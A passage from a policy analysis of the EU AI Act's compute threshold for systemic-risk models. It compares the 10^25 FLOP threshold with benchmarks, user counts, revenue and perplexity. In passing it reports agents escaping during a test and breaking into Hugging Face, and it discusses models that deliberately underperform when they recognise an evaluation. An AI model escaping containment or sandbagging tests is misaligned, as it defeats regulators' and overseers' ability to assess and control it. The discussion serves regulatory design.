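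The number of companies matters as well as the number of models, because a provider can reuse much of its security and many of its testing procedures across its models. Only a dozen developers made the 33 models. Mistral is the only European company among them, and a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude both of its models, which are estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Why the count keeps growing

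If the threshold stays at 10^25, it will cover far more models each year. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast this increase in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

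In that pattern, developers as a group spent roughly ten times as much compute on models ten times as large, so each tenfold band of model size contained about the same number of models. Suppose each band gets 15 new models a year. While the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 covers one band, or 15 new models a year. When the largest run reaches 10^27, the same threshold covers two bands and 30 new models a year, and at 10^28 it covers three bands and 45 models.

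Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It assumed that the largest run's compute would grow 4.6-fold a year. The JRC study also includes a forecast, based on Epoch AI's data.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Total number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | Three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
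| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

The JRC study's range is too wide to be useful for planning. At the low end, the AI Office could know every model well, while at the high end it would struggle even to read the notifications. The other forecasts are more useful, but they cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to a lower bound. Under both forecasts, raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring only temporary relief. By Kumar and Manning's medians, it would halve the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028, but that number would keep rising.

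Later figures suggest that the largest training runs have grown more slowly than these forecasts assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its highest estimate by late 2026 was 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra. That is a 19-fold increase in about 33 months, or slightly less than threefold a year. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would have produced a 66-fold increase. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models also suggests slower growth. Models may therefore reach the upper tier more slowly than expected, but this would be partly because developers are getting more capability from each FLOP, which is also a problem for the threshold.

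### Tying the threshold to the largest run

The Commission could keep the number of newly covered models from growing each year by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example as a tenth of its compute. The threshold would then rise as the largest run grows. Kumar and Manning's median forecast under this rule is a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the plausible range is 6 to 35.

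Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the rule would now give a threshold of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. xAI's release of Grok-3 that month would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, ending the presumption for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B even though their capabilities had not changed. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several frontier models instead, which would smooth out such jumps.

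They also warn that leading companies might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. A company with far more chips than its rivals could train one enormous model and so raise the threshold above all its smaller ones. It would have to meet the upper tier's duties for the enormous model, but its other models would escape the presumption.

Tying the threshold to the leader's compute would also reveal a trade secret, because anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten to learn how much compute the leader had used. It would make planning harder for providers, too. A developer starting a six-month run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP couldn't know whether the threshold would be above or below that figure when the run ended.

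The rule's most serious weakness is that it depends only on training compute. If one company trains a huge but mediocre model while another reaches the frontier with a twentieth as much compute, the rule removes the better model from the tier. A fixed threshold at least doesn't exclude a model because another company trained inefficiently.

### The proposal for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models so that the AI Office can examine each one properly.

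They suggest that the office review the number twice a year with help from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and any evidence of better algorithmic efficiency. Between reviews, the office would keep watching developments and could bring the next review forward. If evaluations kept finding little risk in the models above the threshold, that would be a reason to raise it.

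They expect compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for roughly a doubling. They also want the office to publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall, so that developers aren't surprised by a rule change in the middle of a training run, which typically takes two to six months. It is practical to review the threshold twice a year, but probably not to change it that often, because the Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to each change.

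The proposed threshold of 10^26 didn't match the proposed aim when the study appeared in 2025. It would have covered two of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list, and perhaps a few of the eight without. Covering the top 10 models by compute would have required a threshold of about 3.6 × 10^25, and covering the top 20 would have required about 1.2 × 10^25. The recommendation makes more sense for 2026. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. On that forecast, 10^26 would have met the aim for less than a year before the Commission had to raise it again.

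Erben and colleagues describe two developments that could defeat their approach:

- Developers might keep the same base models and improve them with post-training that takes little compute. Capability would then rise while the count barely moved. They think this would make compute thresholds ineffective, and they saw no sign of it.
- Algorithmic efficiency might improve faster than training compute grows. The threshold would then have to fall, which would bring in old models and might still miss the most advanced ones. They considered this the more pressing risk.

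Both now look closer than they did in 2025. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 without a much better base model, though it used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which counts toward the threshold.

The study assumed that training compute was growing faster than methods were improving, though it noted that the measurements were very uncertain. The later central estimate, a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, suggests that methods are improving faster than compute is growing. That estimate is too uncertain to prove the study wrong, but the assumption behind an ever-rising threshold can no longer be relied on.

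The clearest test of a 10^26 threshold is whether the best models exceed it. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not, including some that advanced the frontier. The presumption would miss those frontier models, although they are exactly the models that the Act's definition describes. The Commission could still designate each one, but designation works best for occasional exceptions. If the Commission had to designate several leading models every year, the threshold would no longer save it much work.

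The present threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers GPT-4 and other models that would now look ordinary. This matters less than the number of such models suggests, since providers withdraw old models and the duties end when a model is no longer in circulation. New models that used a lot of compute without becoming very capable are more troublesome, but their providers can submit a rebuttal.

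No compute threshold can separate old models from better new ones that used the same compute, but the Commission could still choose a sensible threshold using information it can demand from providers. It could list the models it considers the most advanced and find the lowest training compute among them. The threshold should be somewhat below that figure. The Commission could then count the other new models above the threshold. If there are few, the threshold works reasonably well, but if there are dozens, compute no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest.

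On the public evidence, a threshold of 10^26 fails this test. A smaller increase, to 2 or 3 × 10^25, would be less risky, but most of the models it would remove are old and few will matter for long. The case for going below 10^25 is also weak so far, because DeepSeek-R1 is the only clear example of a model near the frontier that used less training compute. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 seems the better choice until the AI Office has compared the actual figures.

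### What the AI Office can handle

The best practical argument for a higher threshold is that the AI Office is small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report from late September that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

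The number of models such a team could examine depends on how thorough its evaluations are. Suppose a full evaluation takes four people three months, or one person-year. A unit of 36 could do 36 evaluations a year if it did nothing else. If half its time went to reading notifications, answering rebuttals and investigating incidents, it could do 18, which is within the JRC paper's target of 10 to 20 models. The paper leaves the office's real capacity as an open question.

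But the upper tier can include more models than the office can examine, because the Act requires providers to do the testing and the office can choose whose work to check. Tax authorities similarly audit only a small share of returns but still require the rest to be filed. Fifty providers that test their own models and may face an inspection could well reduce risk more than fifteen under close supervision and thirty-five with no duty to test.

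This depends on a credible chance of being caught. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute. If the office can't check any of them, adding more providers to the tier mostly adds paperwork.

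A higher threshold would reduce some of the office's work but add other work. If it were 10^26 FLOP, providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission, so the office would have to look for the dangerous ones itself. It could still request technical documentation, which includes a compute figure, for models that aren't open-source. But it would have to know which models to ask about, and finding unreported models is harder than reading notifications.

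Setting the threshold according to the Commission's workload is also legally difficult, because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the thresholds to reflect the state of the art and doesn't mention workload. Staffing is also a political choice that the EU can reverse in its next budget, so it would be odd to exempt models from safety duties because the office had only 36 people to evaluate them in 2026.

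### Attempts to change the threshold since 2025

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government called on the Commission to urgently review the threshold and the criteria and indicators around it, and to update them by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), who obtained the document, reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that it also called for a pause in new legislation. They described the French economy ministry as trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral.

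LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, a February 2025 summary, described how newer training methods were undermining compute thresholds and called the Commission under-resourced. It warned that the code of practice could have little effect if the Commission didn't classify models correctly.

By July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. According to Bertuzzi, experts including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. Those who agreed that the number was outdated did not necessarily agree on where to set it. Governments that wanted to protect local companies had a reason to raise it regardless of the evidence on capability.

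The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify the EU's digital rules, and the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. But no delegated act followed the briefing.

In the internal note from February 2026 that LexisNexis describes, the Commission kept a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, but its top priority was an act on enforcement procedures. The Commission left unclear whether it might still adopt the "de-prioritised" criteria for systemic risk in 2026. Keeping the review while de-prioritising the criteria was awkward, because better criteria would make it easier to decide how much the presumption should depend on compute.

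By 9 April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The original threshold was still in place when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

That summer's security incidents probably made raising the threshold harder to defend. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted. Exempting dozens of models a few weeks later would have made the Commission look careless.

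However, the incident isn't a good argument for lowering the threshold. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the Act excludes models still in research or prototyping, so a different compute figure would not bring such models under the Act. Huxiu's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, treats this exclusion as a structural gap in the law.

In December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. On 16 November, the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and recent technical developments, and the AI Board discussed similar developments two days later. Uuk summarized both meetings without mentioning a plan to change the threshold. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027. Even if the Commission had adopted a delegated act at the start of December, the normal objection period would have lasted until about then.

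## Measures other than training compute

Erben and colleagues call training compute the best proxy available before deployment and write that other metrics score worse. We can test this by asking whether each alternative tracks risk, whether developers know it before release, whether outsiders can check it, and how easily a developer can game it.

### Turning benchmark scores into a legal trigger

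The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a companion to the JRC study on compute, designed a score that could place a model in the upper tier. They proposed six public benchmarks and demonstrated the method with four:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten answer options per question
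- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes each
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks

They ran these on 33 models and then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences among the models. One such sum explained 69% of the variation, which means that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

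score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator then picks a reference model it considers just advanced enough and uses that model's score as the threshold. The study used GPT-4o as an example, but by July 2025 the researchers thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
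|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

Training compute and benchmark scores rank two of these models in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scored below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold and scored well above GPT-4o. V3 came out five months after Llama, so its developer could use newer methods, which can raise a model's benchmark score without raising its training compute.

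The score is less reliable close to the threshold. Mistral Large missed it by 0.051, equivalent to about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or three of its 198 questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the results, and only about 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. But only one of those pairs matters to a provider in Mistral's position, and random error in a test run could determine whether it has the upper tier's duties.

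### Saturation, test conditions and deliberate underperformance

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to full marks that their results no longer show which is better. A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90 on this scale, and o3-mini had already reached 3.1 by early 2025. A threshold raised to keep pace with the best models would soon approach the maximum score.

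Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and retiring a benchmark once the top three models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. The retirement rule may work too slowly. If 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and the benchmark is never retired unless the regulator lowers the assumed ceiling, which the study allows. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval was saturated by May 2025, yet the top three results in their data ranged from about 94% to 97%.

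Epoch AI's capability index works better because it has no fixed maximum, but people still have to keep writing harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. DeepSeek-R1 is better at reasoning than V3, its base model, yet it finished near the bottom of the table because it repeatedly used up its token allowance before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their data as a proof of concept with known failures. Their full results contain at least one other odd score. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of o1-preview, possibly because they filled in a few missing results statistically.

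A legal test would need much stricter procedures. The study suggests having models reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and averaging three runs on most question sets. For longer tasks, the model would get a standard set of tools for running commands, writing code and editing files. The regulator would have to update these tools regularly, or the test would understate what customers can do with the model.

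A provider near a legal threshold may want a low score, although developers normally want high ones. It could train the model to do badly on one benchmark or give it poor tools during testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect providers' concern for their reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same scores. They would also ban training on the test questions, let the regulator keep some questions secret, and use the regulator's result if the regulator gets substantially better performance from the model by the same method.

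These precautions are aimed at companies, and they work less well if the model itself behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A model that held back could get a low score even if its provider followed every instruction. Secret questions wouldn't help if the model recognised the test's format. Testers could instead briefly train a copy of the model on similar problems and see whether its results improve sharply, which would suggest that it already had the ability.

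Benchmarks track capability better than training compute does, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat them. Their main disadvantage is that the actual scores come too late for a developer to use them in deciding when to start protecting the weights.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, describes capability tests as the best metric. It proposes them only as an optional alternative to compute, however, because benchmarks saturate, fall out of use and lack common standards. Optional tests would mostly help providers that expect their models to score poorly, and would do little to identify capable models below the compute threshold.

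### Safety benchmarks

A general score can miss a particular danger. A model that is mediocre at mathematics might still be good at finding flaws in software. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another JRC companion study, therefore proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and their results on tests for specific harms.

Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity quite mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are only beginning. In one early manipulation test, a model tries to persuade another model to hand over money. AI Luminate, a broader benchmark, uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers across 12 kinds of hazard, and keeps some of the prompts private to make cheating harder. Many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

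The failure rate on a safety benchmark measures how often a model gives a harmful answer, not whether it could give one. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would pass, but someone with the weights might remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The Commission already does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the upper tier, and good benchmark results shouldn't count for more. It would be safer to use these benchmarks only to add models to the tier, and to test for dangerous knowledge on a version without refusals.

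### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), the JRC companion study, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, but reading an article the chatbot wrote doesn't, because counting readers would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

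Each month, companies with more than a certain number of users would report how many people had sent each model more than a set number of requests. The Commission would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold, probably in the millions. Annex XIII contains no such reporting duty, and the study leaves open whether the Act allows one.

A business customer that runs its own chatbot on the model would report the chatbot's users, although this would count some people twice. According to the study, public substitutes such as downloads and search traffic are inadequate because they don't show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because few people know which version of a model they are using.

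The numbers also arrive late. If a model released in January passes the threshold in June, the Commission learns this in July, after half a year of use. A company might also restart the count every few months by replacing the model with a new version, unless the Commission treated the versions as one model, as it does when counting compute.

User numbers also miss models that are dangerous even with few users, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. They worry about smaller effects that add up, such as a political slant, a stereotype or a false claim about climate change that a chatbot repeats to millions of people. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already, including with models far from the frontier.

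Reach is therefore a reasonable measure of a different risk. Using it would bring a different group of models into the upper tier, and some of that tier's duties would suit them badly, since protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to help, but they note that the draft code of practice they examined treated risks such as bias as secondary.

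### Revenue and the regulation of companies

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines compute with revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must, for example, publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Only "large" frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

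Revenue is easy to establish before training starts, and auditors already check it. A company can't hide it without risking fraud charges, and counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving the work into a small subsidiary. But revenue is only weakly related to danger. A start-up with billions from investors could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. Röttger and colleagues prefer user numbers to revenue or staff size for deciding who must report, because a small company may serve many people. Spending on training is also a weak measure according to the industry response to the Commission, on the grounds that investment is even further removed from capability than compute.

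The revenue test in SB 53 can only reduce the number of companies with the heavier duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue isn't a frontier developer if it trains all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The test protects small developers, but it doesn't extend the law to capable models trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold.

Regulating companies instead of single models would be a larger change. One argument for it is that security, incident reporting and risk management depend on a company's staff and procedures, which are much the same for all its models. A company-wide rule would also avoid many disputes about counting, such as whether an update is a new model or which of several models a synthetic dataset belongs to. If the trigger were a company's total compute for research and training, abandoned experiments would count as well.

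Such a rule could also cover models that a company uses only internally, including research models like the ones behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests questions a regulator might ask: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

Outsiders would find these figures difficult to check. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered. A regulator with legal powers could see more than METR's readers did, but it would still depend largely on the company's own records.

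Company-wide rules also don't settle which of a company's models need testing. A large company may have one frontier model and fifty small translation models. The rules also might not cover a small firm that fine-tunes a published frontier model for hacking. To adopt such rules, EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act itself, because Article 51 classifies models and a delegated act can't make it classify companies.

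### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their pre-trained models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not exceed them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

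OpenAI published its own pre-training loss figures (the logarithm of perplexity) for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but did not say where the first limit should be.

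A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Their plan goes further than the Act, which places duties on a provider that passes 10^25 FLOP but doesn't forbid it to continue. The measure could be used either to trigger duties or to set limits.

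Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better data and architectures even if the FLOP count stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one metric among several, and quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A developer also knows a model's perplexity well before release, and can forecast it from smaller training runs.

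Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have nearly the same loss.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. One way is to change how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a passage is 1,000. Its loss per token is 0.80 if the passage is split into 1,250 tokens and 0.67 if it is split into 1,500 shorter ones, though the model predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. A developer that wanted to stay clear of the limit could use longer tokens.

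Dividing the error by the number of characters would fix this problem. Choosing the text is harder. If the text is secret, as with OpenAI's internal code, outsiders can't repeat the measurement. If it is public, a developer can adjust the training data to raise or lower the result, for instance by leaving most code out of pre-training and teaching the model to program afterwards.

The remaining objection is that a developer that reached the limit could keep its base model and spend more on reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable without changing the score. Kaplan argues that the limit would encourage developers to do this. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used for reinforcement learning.

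Loss would be more useful to the AI Office as a cross-check than as a threshold. If a model predicts text as well as the leading models but does much worse on capability tests, its provider may have done little post-training, the testers may have set it up badly, or someone may be concealing what it can do. The office would have good reason to find out which.

### A cheap filter followed by fuller tests

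| Measure | Does it track risk? | When is it known? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, but less well as methods improve | Before training | Partly, from hardware records | Fairly hard |
| Capability benchmarks | Better, though they miss some specific dangers | Late in training | Yes, with access to the model | No, low scores are easy to produce |
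| Safety benchmarks | Most directly, where good tests exist | Late in training | Yes, with access to the model | No, for the same reason |
| Number of users | Only for harms that come from wide use | Months after release | Only from company records | Partly |
| Revenue | Barely | Before training | Yes, from audited accounts | Fairly hard |
| Perplexity | Only the strength of the base model | After pre-training | Only with the base model and an agreed text | No |

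The main argument for using the measures in sequence is that those available earliest are the least informative about risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute should serve as a first filter. Vanschoren would apply the same principle to testing, with a cheap screening for every general-purpose model and expensive safety tests only for those that score well.

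Hobbhahn and colleagues divide the screening into three steps, so that weak models drop out after one or two. As a guide, they suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Applying those limits to Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough cost for a staged test. For the last stage, Vanschoren says only that thorough safety testing is expensive, so the table assumes one person-year of work.

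| Stage | What it adds | Result for Llama 3.1 405B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | A warning before training | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold | A calculation |
| MMLU-Pro | Excludes plainly weak models | 73.2%, above the cut-off of 65% | Up to $1,000 and 3 days |
| GPQA-diamond and MATH | Tests harder reasoning | 35.9% and 45.2%, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% | Up to $2,000 and 6 days |
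| HumanEval and two tests of longer tasks | Gives the overall score | 0.523 without the longer tasks, below GPT-4o's 0.993 | Up to $3,000 and 9 days |
| Targeted safety tests | Looks for specific dangers | Not part of the study | About one person-year |

The study doesn't make clear whether a model drops out at the second step if it fails one of the two tests or only if it fails both. The outcome for Llama is the same either way, because it also falls short on the overall score. All the capability tests would cost at most $6,000 and take at most 18 working days. Training Llama would have cost about $27 million at Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, so the tests would cost at most roughly 0.02% as much as the training.

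With GPT-4o as the reference, this design would have spared Meta the most expensive stage. Under the Act as it stands, Meta could have submitted the same results in a rebuttal. Even with a low general score, I think a short check for dangerous biological and hacking skills would have been worth the money, because Meta published the weights and can't take them back. Vanschoren's design similarly includes quick tests for manipulation and loss of control in the first screening, and it sends models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, to the fuller tests whatever their score.

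Filtering by compute before running the benchmarks can miss efficient models. If only models above 10^25 FLOP had to take the benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 would never have taken them, though it would have passed every step. Since the first benchmark costs no more than about $1,000 and most developers run it anyway, the compute filter for this stage could be much lower than the threshold for the full duties, for example 10^24 FLOP, which would have included V3.

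It would also have included DeepSeek-R1, but the model would then have been exempted after the first benchmark, where it scored 49.9% because it ran out of tokens. A low score should therefore exempt a model only after someone has read a sample of its answers and confirmed that the test worked.
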